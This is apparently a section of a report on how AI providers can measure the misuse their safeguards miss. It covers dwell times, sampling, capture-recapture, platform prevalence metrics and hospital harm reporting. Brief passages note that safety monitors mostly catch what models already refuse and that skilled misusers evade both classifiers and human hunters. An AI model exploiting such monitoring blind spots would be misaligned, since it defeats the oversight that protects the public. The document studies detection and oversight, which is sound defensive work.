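Some alerts never get any attention. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a literature survey, defines an "uninvestigated rate" as the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. An AI provider could already calculate this for its own review queue because, unlike recall, it doesn't require knowing what the detectors missed.

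Analysts also make mistakes about the alerts they do open. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 employees of a SOC real alarms from their own systems and asked whether each one indicated a true security problem. The employees were right in 83% of cases but could rarely justify their answers correctly. Twelve people in one SOC are too few for a precise error rate, and people may take more care when a researcher is asking. Some of the errors, such as believing a false alarm, would also be harmless to security. Still, the missing justifications are worrying, because if a reviewer closes a true alarm and can't explain why, it is difficult to know what to correct.

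The usual response to too many false alarms is to narrow the rule. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied how this happens in SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that organisations can translate for their own monitoring systems. In December 2022, for example, upgrades of Microsoft's Defender software kept triggering a rule that looks for deleted or disabled security tasks. A maintainer fixed this by changing the rule to ignore all changes made by machine accounts, which belong to computers rather than people. The fix was sensible, but it had no expiry or review date.

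Across nine years and 8,234 revisions, maintainers added such exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. About 87% of exclusions were still in force three years later. Maintainers were no more likely to remove one when the rule was the collection's only coverage for a particular attack technique, which is where a blind spot would matter most. These counts are a little uncertain because they come from an automatic test, and hand-checking showed that about one in six of the changes it picked out was not an exclusion. It is also impossible to tell from a public collection how many attacks the exclusions let through in practice. Exclusions pile up because somebody has an urgent reason to add one when a rule raises too many false alarms, but nobody is responsible for finding out what an old one was for so that it can be removed.

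The study also contains an example of the problem with dwell time. Earlier researchers had looked at narrowed rules that maintainers later restored, and reported a median of 114.5 hours until restoration. That figure left out every change that nobody had reversed, so it makes narrowing look like a temporary measure that lasts less than five days. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran could include those changes because the public record shows each exclusion from the day someone added it. Nobody has such a record for intrusions or AI misuse, so the same correction isn't possible there.

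In other cases there is no alert to follow up, because nothing monitors the machine the intruder uses. Espionage groups favour routers and other network devices on which defenders usually can't install detection software. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026, executive edition) gives an average stay of 393 days for intrusions using one tool designed for such devices, while companies commonly keep logs for only 90 days. Missing records delay discovery and also make measurements of dwell time unreliable, since investigators can count only from the earliest surviving evidence. AI providers have a similar problem wherever they don't keep the text of requests and replies.

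### How long AI misuse lasts

No AI provider appears to publish dwell times as Mandiant does. Anthropic's September 2026 report gives durations for a few of its cases. Two involved stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model at the customer's expense. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data for extortion, used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The French-speaking hacker who rotated among stolen keys ran a campaign against European parties and media for a month. In a third case, a researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals.

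These durations look similar to Mandiant's, but the comparison means little. Anthropic's cases aren't typical, and its figures show how long people used Claude, which may differ from how long they went unnoticed. Anthropic doesn't say why use of the stolen key ended after three weeks. It might have blocked the key, the owner might have cancelled it, or the criminals might have moved on to another one.

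Many of the other time spans in the report are periods Anthropic chose for counting activity. It counted the fake dating apps' messages over two weeks in April 2026, and more than 12 million exchanges from DeepSeek over 14 days in July. These figures help in judging the scale of an operation, but the operation may have started well before the counting period.

Published dates allow a rough calculation for a few cases. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites, most of which drew few real readers. Anthropic writes that it "detected signs of coordinated inauthentic behavior on September 11, 2025", when the sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other. The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the disruption came more than eleven weeks later. Anthropic may have noticed the articles the day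 they appeared and needed all that time to identify the operator and act, or it may have worked out the date afterwards, in which case the network may have gone unnoticed for most of the period. A provider would address slow detection differently from slow investigation and response.

It can be just as hard to say when the activity started. The Russian drone-swarm team opened its accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 but began the weapons project in mid-May. Anthropic's report ends in August, so the project ran for at most about three and a half months before the ban. Counting from when the oldest account was opened could give eight months or more, most of it before the weapons project began.

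A provider that wanted to publish dwell times would therefore need several dates for each operation. An invented case shows how much depends on the choice:

| Date | Event | Days since first forbidden request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | User opens an account | – |
| 1 March | User makes the first forbidden request | 0 |
| 10 March | A classifier flags the account | 9 |
| 20 March | A reviewer recognises the misuse | 19 |
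| 22 March | The provider bans the account | 21 |
| 25 March | The user returns under another name | 24 |

The provider could truthfully report 9, 19, 21 or 80 days, depending on which dates it picked. The 80 days run from the opening of the account to the ban. The most sensible dwell time is probably the 19 days from the first forbidden request to when a person recognised the misuse. The provider should report the classifier's flag on day 9 separately, because the wait after it is a problem with review, not detection. The two days between that recognition and the ban are also worth reporting, because they show how quickly the provider acts on what it knows.

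The starting point needs adjusting for some kinds of misuse. With a stolen key, the period should start when the thief first uses it, since all earlier activity is the rightful owner's. The provider may struggle to tell the two users apart, especially if the thief deliberately mixes their traffic with the owner's. A reseller's account may need a separate period for each customer. If the provider kept no text, or the text it kept doesn't go back far enough, it can give only a minimum duration, and it should report how many cases this affects.

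Counting only up to a ban can also understate how long misuse lasts. After Anthropic banned the virologists' platform, the same people continued the same research, so closing the case at the ban would have missed that later activity. A provider could instead record the last known activity of the whole operation, including any accounts that replaced the banned ones, and keep the case open for some months.

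A short dwell time would not prove that the provider responded well. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the failure came after OpenAI had banned the account, however long the activity had gone undetected before that.

To avoid the distortions in Mandiant's series, a provider could group operations by the month in which they began and update each group as it discovers more of them. The figures for January 2026 might show short durations in March and much longer ones a year later, once the slow cases had been found. Publishing both would keep readers from mistaking the early figure for the final one. The provider could also separate fraud from weapons work and publish the whole distribution, or at least the share of operations that lasted more than a month and more than a year. Otherwise, thousands of quickly banned spam accounts could produce a median of a few hours and hide a handful of operations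 that lasted most of the year.

Even an accurate count of days may be too coarse a measure when the model carries out most of the misuse. Kutscher reports that the median time for one criminal group to hand a compromised system to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Anthropic describes criminals going from one stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. The reseller's customer who was applying for a poxvirus grant had Claude draft the whole application, from the central hypothesis to the statistics, in about an hour. Discovery within a day would be excellent by Mandiant's standards, but in cases like these the work would already be finished. Alongside the number of days, a provider could usefully report how many requests the model had answered before anyone noticed.

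## How can a provider estimate how much misuse it misses?

Dwell times describe only activity that somebody eventually found. To estimate how much remains unfound, a provider has to check conversations its detectors did not flag. The simplest way is to have people review a random sample of all conversations, whatever their classifier score, much as hospital researchers reread patients' charts for unreported harm. If reviewers find misuse in 20 of 10,000 conversations, prevalence is about 0.2%. If the classifier had flagged 12 of those 20, its recall is about 60%.

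### Random samples and rare misuse

If one conversation in 100,000 is misuse, a random sample of 100,000 contains one case on average, and 37% of such samples contain none. Reviewing the sample at a minute per conversation would take one person about 1,670 hours, most of a working year. Even if the sample contained one case, the provider would learn almost nothing about recall, since it would know only whether the classifier flagged that one conversation.

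A random sample that contains no misuse still gives an upper limit on the misuse rate. If a fraction p of all conversations are misuse, the chance that n randomly chosen ones are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a provider that reads n random conversations and finds no misuse can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 100,000 sampled conversations are all harmless, the limit is 3 in 100,000, which would still allow 30,000 cases of misuse among a billion conversations.

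In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) used the rule of three to estimate how often Ash, a live mental-health chatbot, fails to offer crisis resources to users who talk about suicide or self-harm. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes Ash. These failures aren't misuse, but the sampling problem is the same. Clinicians read 600 random conversations and found six in which users talked about suicide or self-harm. Ash had offered help in all six, so the rule gives a ceiling of 3/600, or 0.5% of all conversations.

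That ceiling is a share of all conversations, most of which had nothing to do with self-harm. Only six conversations could have gone wrong, and none did. At the same level of confidence, the failure rate among such conversations could still be as high as 39% (1 − 0.05^(1/6)). An AI provider would make the same mistake if it announced that missed misuse is at most 0.5% of traffic and let readers assume that it catches 99.5% of misuse.

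### Looking harder where misuse is likelier

A provider can get a better estimate from the same amount of review by using the classifier's scores to choose which conversations to read. In a stratified sample, it groups conversations by score, reviews a different share of each group, and scales up each group's results to estimate the total.

| Classifier score | Conversations | Reviewed | Misuse found | Estimated misuse |
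|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Just below the threshold | 9,000 | 900 | 18 | 180 |
| Low | 990,000 | 9,900 | 1 | 100 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 11,800 | 419 | 680 |

Reviewers read one in ten of the conversations just below the threshold, so each case of misuse they find there counts as ten. Each case in the low-scoring group counts as 100. The estimated total is 680, of which the classifier flagged 400, so its recall is about 59%.

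The recall estimate depends heavily on that single low-scoring case. Without it, the estimate would have been 400/580, or 69%. Using the usual 95% range for a count of one, finding one case in 9,900 is compatible with about 3 to 557 cases in the whole group. Recall could therefore be between 35% and 69%, even if the estimate for the middle group is exactly right. Publishing "59%" without this range would greatly overstate the precision of the estimate.

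Reviewers need to sample the low-scoring group too, even if they must read 9,900 conversations there to find one case, because skipping it would hide the misuse that the classifier is worst at recognising. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) includes a real check of this kind. A language model had labelled conversations on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as toxic or not, and a second program had flagged doubtful labels for people to check. Reviewers then read 5,000 of the 122,883 conversations that the second program had not flagged. They found 11 wrong labels, seven on harmless conversations and four on toxic ones. The four were among 4,800 conversations labelled harmless, a rate of about one in 1,200. At that rate, roughly 100 toxic conversations would be labelled harmless in the whole unflagged group.

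Stratifying makes the estimate more precise, but only to a limited extent. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) gives an example in which 0.2% of video views broke the site's rules and 4,000 views were sampled each day. The lowest-risk group had 80% of all views but only 52% of the sample, while the highest-risk group had 1% of views and 6% of the sample. The standard deviation of the daily estimate, a measure of its typical error, was 0.054 percentage points. A plain random sample of the same size would have given about 0.071, so stratifying removed roughly a quarter of the error. It couldn't remove much more because a fifth of the violating views were in the lowest-risk group, where they were very rare.

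Pinterest, an image-sharing site, gives each item its own chance of being sampled instead of sorting items into a few groups. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) explains that widely seen items and items with high risk scores are more likely to be sampled. The system then weights each result to correct for these unequal chances. For the same number of labels, the company found 6 to 11 times as many violations as when it sampled by views alone.

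Relying too heavily on the scores makes the estimate less certain, however. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, a moderate preference for high scores narrowed the uncertainty by 46%, but a very strong preference made it almost three times as wide as the moderate one did, probably because the rare violation with a low score then carries a very large weight. This is a serious limitation for AI providers, because many of the misses they most want to count have low scores.

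### When the reviewers are wrong

As misuse gets rarer, reviewers' mistakes matter more and tend to push the estimate up. If reviewers in the invented example wrongly labeled one harmless conversation in 5,000 as misuse, they would report about two false cases in the low-scoring sample, which would add about 200 nonexistent cases to the provider's estimate. They would also sometimes overlook real misuse, but the sample contains only one real case they could miss.

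Dobi and colleagues describe a standard correction for reviewer error: true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f), where r is the share of real violations that reviewers recognise and f is the share of harmless items that they wrongly flag. If measured prevalence is 0.19%, r is 90% and f is 0.1%, the corrected figure is about 0.1%, and slightly more than half of the apparent misuse was reviewer error. The correction works badly when f isn't known precisely, but apparent cases are few, so a provider can have several people re-examine each one.

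Misuse that reviewers overlook is harder to find, especially when no single conversation reveals it. A reviewer who saw one of the Moscow procurement manager's tender documents would probably have marked it harmless. A random sample of conversations therefore measures only misuse that is visible within one conversation. Sampling accounts and reading each account's recent history would catch more, but it takes longer and intrudes more on the account holder's privacy. The provider can't later sample traffic under zero data retention, because it hasn't stored that traffic.

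AI reviewers make much larger samples practical. Pinterest's language model labels more than a million items a day, and people check a random subset. If an AI provider labelled a sample of a million conversations a day this way and one in 100,000 were misuse, the sample would contain ten cases. Suppose the model caught all ten and also wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless conversations. Staff would have 110 conversations to read each day, which is manageable.

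The harder problem is misuse that the labelling model also misses, particularly if it has the same blind spots as the classifier. Stamatis and colleagues had an AI judge screen 20,000 conversations with the chatbot Ash, and clinicians reviewed those that the judge flagged but Ash's own safety classifier did not. The clinicians confirmed that the classifier had missed 80 cases. Ash had offered crisis resources anyway in 77 of them, which left three complete failures. A random sample of 600 conversations would have had less than a 9% chance of including even one such failure, so the judge was clearly useful. But there is only weak evidence that it found nearly everything. It flagged all six relevant conversations in a random sample, but six is so few that its true recall could be as low as 54%.

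### Comparing two searches

A provider can also estimate what it misses by comparing two searches for the same misuse, without anyone having to read thousands of innocent people's conversations. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace it to an 1896 count of fish migrating into the Limfjord, in Denmark. A biologist catches and marks n₁ animals from a population of unknown size N, releases them, later catches n₂, and counts the m that are marked. If every animal is equally easy to catch, the marked share of the second catch, m/n₂, should be about the same as the marked share of the population, n₁/N, so N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

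Suppose a provider's classifiers find 200 accounts engaged in misuse, its threat hunters find 50, and 20 of those accounts are found by both. The estimated total is 200 × 50 / 20 = 500. The provider knows of 230 accounts (200 + 50 − 20), so about 270 would remain unseen. Because the overlap is only 20 accounts, chance alone could put the estimated total anywhere from very roughly 340 to 640.

That range assumes that all accounts are equally easy to find, which is almost certainly false. An account that neither method could ever find adds nothing to n₁, n₂ or m, so the formula can't count it. Accounts that are merely hard to find cause a milder version of the same problem:

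| | Easy accounts | Hard accounts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 250 | 1,250 | 1,500 |
| Classifiers find | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Hunters find | 26 | 24 | 50 |
| Both find | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The provider sees the same three numbers, 200, 50 and 20, and again estimates 500 accounts, but the real total is three times as high. Both methods find a disproportionate share of the accounts that are easy to detect, so their overlap is large and the provider underestimates how many accounts it missed.

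Safeguards for language models seem to overlap on easy cases. The monitors tested in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) were more likely to catch requests that the model refused than requests that it answered. Disease researchers face a similar difficulty. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* used a formula that estimates a lower bound because the researchers expected milder cases of whooping cough to be less likely to reach any medical record.

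Lists can also overlap because one team told another what it found. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) shows that such referrals between sources can seriously bias the estimate, because the second source never found those cases by itself. If 10 of the 20 shared accounts reached the hunters as tips from the classifier team, the hunters found only 40 accounts themselves, 10 of which were also on the classifiers' list. Excluding those tips raises the estimate from 500 to 800.

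Ordinary threat hunting can bias the estimate in the other direction. Hunters look for activity that has raised no alert, so they may skip accounts that the classifiers have flagged. The overlap would then be tiny and the estimated total far too high. With no overlap, the formula divides by zero. To use this method, a provider would have to let some hunters search without knowing what the classifiers had flagged, and follow up on the accounts only after comparing the lists.

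The provider would also have to recognise when two accounts belong to the same operation. If the classifiers find one account and the hunters find the other, a provider that counts operations but doesn't connect the two accounts will record no overlap, and will overestimate how much it misses. A third list, such as accounts reported by outsiders, can help detect some of these problems. But nobody can directly test whether the assumptions hold, as *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* points out about official registers of deaths at work.

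*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested the method by estimating how many AI agent actions were missing from all of several incomplete logs, in settings where the true total was known. On a live system with real recording failures, the 95% range contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs. The method failed in simulations where the logs lost more of the actions that the remaining record could not capture. When the loss of those actions rose by a fifth, the range contained the true number only 19% of the time, down from about 95%. The range barely widened, so an analyst could not have detected the problem from the result.

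Misusers who are good at evading both classifiers and hunters would create the same kind of hidden gap. A provider that has kept its two searches separate could reasonably say "at least about 500 accounts", allowing for chance, but it shouldn't present 500 as its best guess of the total.

### What social platforms measure

Social platforms have published sampled estimates of what they miss for years. Facebook (2019), now part of Meta, explained that content nobody detects or reports can be a bigger reason people see harmful posts than slow removal. Its prevalence measure therefore estimates the share of all content views that went to violating content, whether or not the company caught it. YouTube's equivalent is the violative view rate.

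The figures below come from Google's *Transparency Report* and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

| | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, most rules | 0.63–0.72% (late 2017) | 0.08–0.09% (late 2024) |
| Facebook, adult nudity and sexual activity | 0.10–0.11% (late 2025) | 0.07–0.08% (spring 2026) |
| Facebook, violent and graphic content | 0.15–0.16% (late 2025) | 0.20–0.21% (spring 2026) |
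| Instagram, violent and graphic content | 0.09–0.10% (late 2025) | 0.14–0.15% (spring 2026) |

Because these companies sample views instead of counting removals, the measure can show when the problem is getting worse. It can also change for reasons unrelated to the detectors. Meta attributes the drop in nudity to language models that closed gaps in its enforcement, and the rise in violent content to world events. A few months earlier, the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram had risen from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), prevalence only "appeared to increase" because the company had changed how it trained its reviewers and organised their work.

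Changing the rules has a similar effect. YouTube tightened its policy on online gambling in early 2025, and Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records a slight rise in the violative view rate as a result. In a single quarter of 2021, the rate halved from 0.19–0.21% to 0.09–0.11%. Detection may have improved that quickly, but such a sharp drop could also reflect a change in measurement. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs* warn that comparisons between reports may not reflect real improvement. They add that the published ranges do not account for reviewer error and that the rate excludes spam and livestreams.

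Both companies have had outsiders check their methods. In Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), the accounting firm Ernst & Young found the calculations behind Meta's figures for the last quarter of 2021 fairly stated, but gave no opinion on whether Meta had labelled the content correctly. Barnett endorsed YouTube's method in a review that Google paid for, but he had no access to the underlying data and didn't assess the reviewers' work. His conclusion also gives the rate as about 0.01%, while his table gives 0.18%. These checks are useful, but they mostly leave out the labelling, which may account for much of the error.

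An AI provider could copy much of this for common misuse such as fraud or spam. It could draw a sample every day, have at least two people judge each apparent case, and publish an estimated range for each kind of harm. Meta has two people review every sampled item, and a third settles disagreements. An outside auditor could also relabel some of the sample, which Meta's did not do.

Prevalence estimates are less useful for rare misuse. In the audited report, Meta gave the prevalence of terrorist propaganda on Facebook only as "at most 0.05%". For an AI provider, the same ceiling would allow up to 500 cases in every million conversations, which is too many if the misuse is weapons development. The platforms also weight content by views, because a post that nobody sees does little harm. An AI provider can't rely on a similar weighting, since one conversation with a capable weapon-maker may matter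 more than a million spam messages. It would need separate estimates for separate harms, and some of them would be little more than ceilings.

Privacy is probably the biggest obstacle. Many videos and posts in the platforms' samples were already public, whereas reviewers in the stratified example above would have read 10,781 harmless private conversations that no detector had flagged. AI labelling reduces the number that people have to read, but users may still object to a second model examining their conversations.

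Pinterest uses the labels from its sample only to measure prevalence, never to remove content or punish anyone. A similar promise might make sampling more acceptable to chatbot users. But a provider could hardly ignore a credible murder plan it found in its sample, so the promise would need a narrow exception for emergencies, and the provider should tell users about that exception in advance.

### Why counts of bans prove little

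A count of bans leaves out the misuse a provider misses, and it depends on what the rules forbid and how many staff can review flags. A count of police referrals, such as OpenAI's, also depends on the provider's threshold for referring a case. A rise in either count could mean that the provider is learning, that misuse is spreading, or that more people are using the product.

Turning a count into a percentage doesn't help if the calculation still leaves out the misses. Meta's "proactive rate" for terrorist propaganda on Facebook was 97.7% in the last quarter of 2021, meaning that Meta found that share of the content it acted on before any user reported it. This rate isn't recall, because it excludes posts that neither Meta nor its users noticed. If users stopped reporting altogether, it would rise to 100% even if Meta's detectors caught no more posts. User reports are also a poor substitute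 for sampling. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed reports.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic's largest published study of banned accounts, has a subtler version of the problem. It covers 832 accounts that the company banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators had found these accounts. The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched it to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques kept by the research organisation MITRE, which gave 13,873 observations.

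They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of ratings for how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

These accounts are a subset of those that Anthropic banned. The researchers chose them because they had enough detail to identify the techniques. That is sensible for studying how hackers use Claude, but the sample is a poor basis for estimating how the whole population of hackers is changing, because the selection may have changed too.

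The same rise can occur without any change in the hackers. Suppose 1,000 low-risk and 500 higher-risk hackers use the model in each half-year. In the first half, the provider finds and documents 20% of each group, or 200 and 100 accounts, so a third of its sample is higher-risk. In the second half, it gets better at investigating higher-risk hackers and documents 50% of them, while still documenting 20% of the others. Its sample now contains 250 higher-risk accounts out of 450, or 56%. Readers would think the threat had grown, although the provider had cut the number of higher-risk hackers it missed from 400 to 250.

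Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They still think the hackers' behaviour changed, because requests shifted towards work inside networks the attacker had already entered. For example, use of Claude to discover accounts on a victim's system rose by 8.9%, while help with phishing fell by 8.6%. These shifts are suggestive, but they come from the same selected accounts, so a new focus on serious intruders when selecting accounts could also have caused them.

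The median account used 16 techniques in both halves, which counts against the idea that Anthropic had merely started keeping fuller records, since more thorough records would probably have raised that number. The change in risk may well be real, but a selected sample of bans can't establish the researchers' further claim that the number of actors using AI for hacking is growing. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study, more cautiously calls the rise in risk "evidence consistent with" AI making attackers more dangerous.

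### A trend that would be evidence of learning

Suppose the provider in the stratified example repeats its sample a year later, with enough reviews to make the estimates reliable. Starting from 680 cases of misuse, it might find any of the following:

| | Misuse | Caught | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 680 | 400 | 280 | 59% |
| Misuse doubles, detectors stay the same | 1,360 | 800 | 560 | 59% |
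| Half the misusers leave for another provider | 340 | 200 | 140 | 59% |
| Detectors improve | 680 | 540 | 140 | 79% |

To tell whether it is learning from misuse, a provider can track recall, the share of misuse its detectors catch, which rises only when the detectors improve. Recall should be estimated from samples that include unflagged conversations. The number of cases caught is a worse measure because it doubles when misuse doubles, even if the provider has learned nothing. The number of misses is better than the number caught, but it falls when misusers go elsewhere as well as when the detectors improve.

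Recall can also rise without the classifier improving. A provider can always increase recall by lowering the threshold for flagging, so it should report false alarms too. It should also report recall separately for each kind of misuse. A wave of clumsy fraud that the classifier mostly catches will raise overall recall, even though the classifier is no better at recognising fraud or weapons work than before.

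The provider would also have to draw the sample in the same way and apply the same rules each time, or relabel some of the old sample whenever the rules change. Otherwise, if reviewers apply a stricter standard this year than last year, the provider may mistake a change in its reviewers' standard for a change in its safeguards. Dobi and colleagues relabel old samples for this reason, and when Pinterest updates the model that guides its sampling, they compare estimates made with the old and new versions.

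This takes a lot of data. In the stratified example, about one low-scoring conversation in 9,900 is misuse. To have an 80% chance of detecting that this rate had halved, a provider would need to review about 470,000 low-scoring conversations in each period, enough to expect roughly 47 cases in the first sample. An AI labeller could do this if its recall were high and didn't change between the two periods. Pinterest, with 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, can typically detect changes of 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next.

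For fraud and spam, a provider could plausibly show within months whether it was missing less misuse. For weapons development, where there may be only a handful of projects among billions of conversations, even a year of sampling might turn up nothing. In that case, the sampling would give only an upper limit on the rate of missed misuse, and the provider would have to judge whether it was learning by how it responded to the few misses it knew about.

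## Why do hospitals miss harm, and why do they learn little from what they record?

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, urged hospitals to have staff report when patients were harmed, so that the hospitals could find the causes and prevent similar harm. Researchers have since tested these reporting systems by reviewing patients' charts for harm and checking whether the hospital had recorded it. The systems missed about half of the harm or more, and most of what they did record led to no known change. An AI provider that starts recording the misuse its safeguards miss could easily have the same problems, leaving much of that misuse unrecorded and learning little from the rest.

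### How incident reporting works

One afternoon in October 2008, a patient in an American hospital got up by herself in the bathroom and fell. Five minutes later an employee logged an incident report, noting that staff had already walked her to the bathroom several times, that her ribs hurt, and that radiology had confirmed no injury. Staff then updated her care plan. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a report by the Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), reproduces the form.

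A report like this goes into a database, where a safety team typically reads new entries every day or at the end of each shift. The team investigates some of them. An investigation can be an informal review on the ward or a root-cause analysis, a structured attempt to trace an event to its underlying causes. If the team finds a problem with how the hospital works, managers may change a policy or practice.

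The inspector general followed 40 recorded events through this process. Nurses had reported 31 of them. Eleven went into single-department logs, and the central safety team usually learned of these only from periodic summaries. In one case, a nurse recorded a pressure ulcer in a skin-wound log, and the safety team couldn't see the entry until someone forwarded a summary at the end of the month.

Administrators at the 34 hospitals involved said they relied heavily on staff reports, although 22 of them also said that staff report too little. They valued the detail in these reports, because someone who was there can explain which step went wrong. They wanted staff to report any harm, and even circumstances that might lead to harm, but none of the hospitals kept a list of events that staff had to report to the incident system.

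### What hospitals fail to record

The inspector general's latest study, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (HHS Office of Inspector General, July 2025), covers Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. Medicare is the public health insurance for older and some disabled Americans. Reviewers found 299 harm events in the medical records of 770 patients. The inspector general then asked the hospitals whether they had captured each event, meaning recorded it in an incident reporting or other surveillance system, and received answers about 266 of them. Hospitals had failed to capture 49% of these 266 events and had definitely captured 94, or 35%. For the other 16%, it was unclear whether they had, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

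TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* lists the hospitals' explanations for the events they missed:

| Explanation | Share of missed events |
|---|---|
| Staff did not consider the event to be harm | 46% |
| Staff could not distinguish it from the patient's underlying disease | 20% |
| Recording such events was not standard practice | 16% |
| The hospital should have captured it | 8% |
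| The harm appeared after the patient had left | 4% |

Only 8% of the misses were lapses by the hospitals' own standards. Most of the others happened because staff or hospital policy defined harm more narrowly than the inspector general did. *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* (Becker's Hospital Review) explains that some hospitals required staff to record only events that caused serious injury or death. The inspector general counted any undesirable outcome of care that the underlying disease had not caused, "regardless of preventability, severity or cause" (study quoted in BenefitsPRO, 2025).

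This definition includes harm that involves no mistake, such as a known side effect of the right drug. Hospitals could reasonably object that it is too broad, and that writing up every such case would overwhelm the safety team with paperwork. But the inspector general's reviewers judged that better care could have prevented 43% of the harm they found. Staff who dismiss an event as a known complication may be right about that patient and still overlook that such complications are happening too often. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Adverse Events Toolkit*, a guide to reviewing medical records, similarly says that staff often don't acknowledge harm because it is so routine.

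The 2012 study had already found this pattern in patients discharged in October 2008. Staff had reported every fall in the sample but only one of 17 catheter-related events, even though catheters are a common cause of harm to Medicare patients. Hospitals often train staff to report falls, which happen at one obvious moment, while a catheter infection develops over days and may look like part of the patient's illness. Administrators worried that this imbalance would shift safety spending towards the harms that are easiest to notice.

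Serious harm did not reliably get more attention. Staff had reported only two of the 18 events in the 2012 sample that ended in permanent disability or death. The unreported events included four in which patients bled to death after receiving blood thinners. In the 2025 study, hospitals were also no more likely to capture severe events than temporary ones.

Hospitals often didn't report even the events they captured to outside bodies. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events externally, and that they had reported five. In one of the unreported cases, the inspector general's physician attributed a patient's death to a five-day delay before surgery. Confusion about definitions also contributed. One hospital didn't report a bowel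 infection because staff thought the patient had arrived with it, although it had developed more than three days after admission.

### Has capture improved since 2012?

Hospitals definitely captured 35% of harm events in the 2025 study, up from 14% in the inspector general's 2012 study. These figures are safer to compare than the shares they missed, which were 49% and 86%, because the 2025 study classed 16% of events as unclear, while the 2012 study counted every event as either captured or not captured.

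The two studies also define capture differently. The earlier study covered only incident reporting systems, including specialised ones such as infection logs, while the later one also included other kinds of surveillance. Fierce Healthcare reports that hospitals found 54% of the 94 captured events by reviewing medical records and 40% by monitoring patients in real time. If those categories don't overlap, at most 6% of the captured events came from staff reports, and voluntary reporting may not have improved.

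The long delay before the survey may have had the opposite effect, making hospitals' systems look worse than they were. Hospitals answered questions in 2023 about events from 2018, whereas the gap in the earlier study was about two years, and some may have lost track of old records. *Adverse Events* (2025), the HHS Office of Inspector General's overview of its work, says only that hospitals "may have improved" at capturing harm. They probably have, by adding automated alerts and record reviews rather than by persuading staff to report more, but the size of the improvement is unknown.

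The inspector general's proposed remedy has changed much less. In 2012, the office recommended that two federal health agencies draw up a list of potentially reportable events, and both agreed. In 2025, it recommended that the same agencies align definitions and create a classification of patient harm. Both agreed again, and the inspector general's tracker lists the recommendation as unimplemented.

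### Searching the records for clues

Finding the harm that staff reports miss requires looking at patients for whom no report was filed. Doctors can do this by reading entire charts, but that takes too long for routine use. In 2003 the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an American non-profit, developed a quicker method called the Global Trigger Tool.

Trained reviewers, usually nurses and pharmacists, search the charts of discharged patients for triggers, which are clues that something may have gone wrong, such as an abnormal laboratory result, an order to stop a drug, or a dose of an antidote. A trigger doesn't prove harm, because a patient may have needed the antidote for an overdose taken at home. When reviewers find a trigger, they read further to decide whether medical care harmed the patient and how badly, and a doctor then checks their conclusion. The inspector general used a modified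 version of the tool in its 2012 study, together with billing codes and readmissions. Reviewers passed 420 cases to doctors, who confirmed 302 harm events.

Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, compared this tool with two cheaper methods. They took 795 random patient records from October 2004 at three large American hospitals. The three methods together detected 393 harm events:

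| Method | Events detected |
|---|---|
| Global Trigger Tool | 354 |
| Automated search of discharge codes | 35 |
| Staff reports | 4 |

These hospitals had won awards or outside funding for their work on safety, so neglect is an unlikely explanation for there being only four staff reports. At one of the three hospitals, a separate team also reviewed in detail all the information held on the sampled patients. Measured against that review, the trigger tool identified 94.9% of the harmed patients, and staff reports identified none. A fuller automated search of discharge codes identified 46.6%, but also wrongly flagged about one in ten of the unharmed patients.

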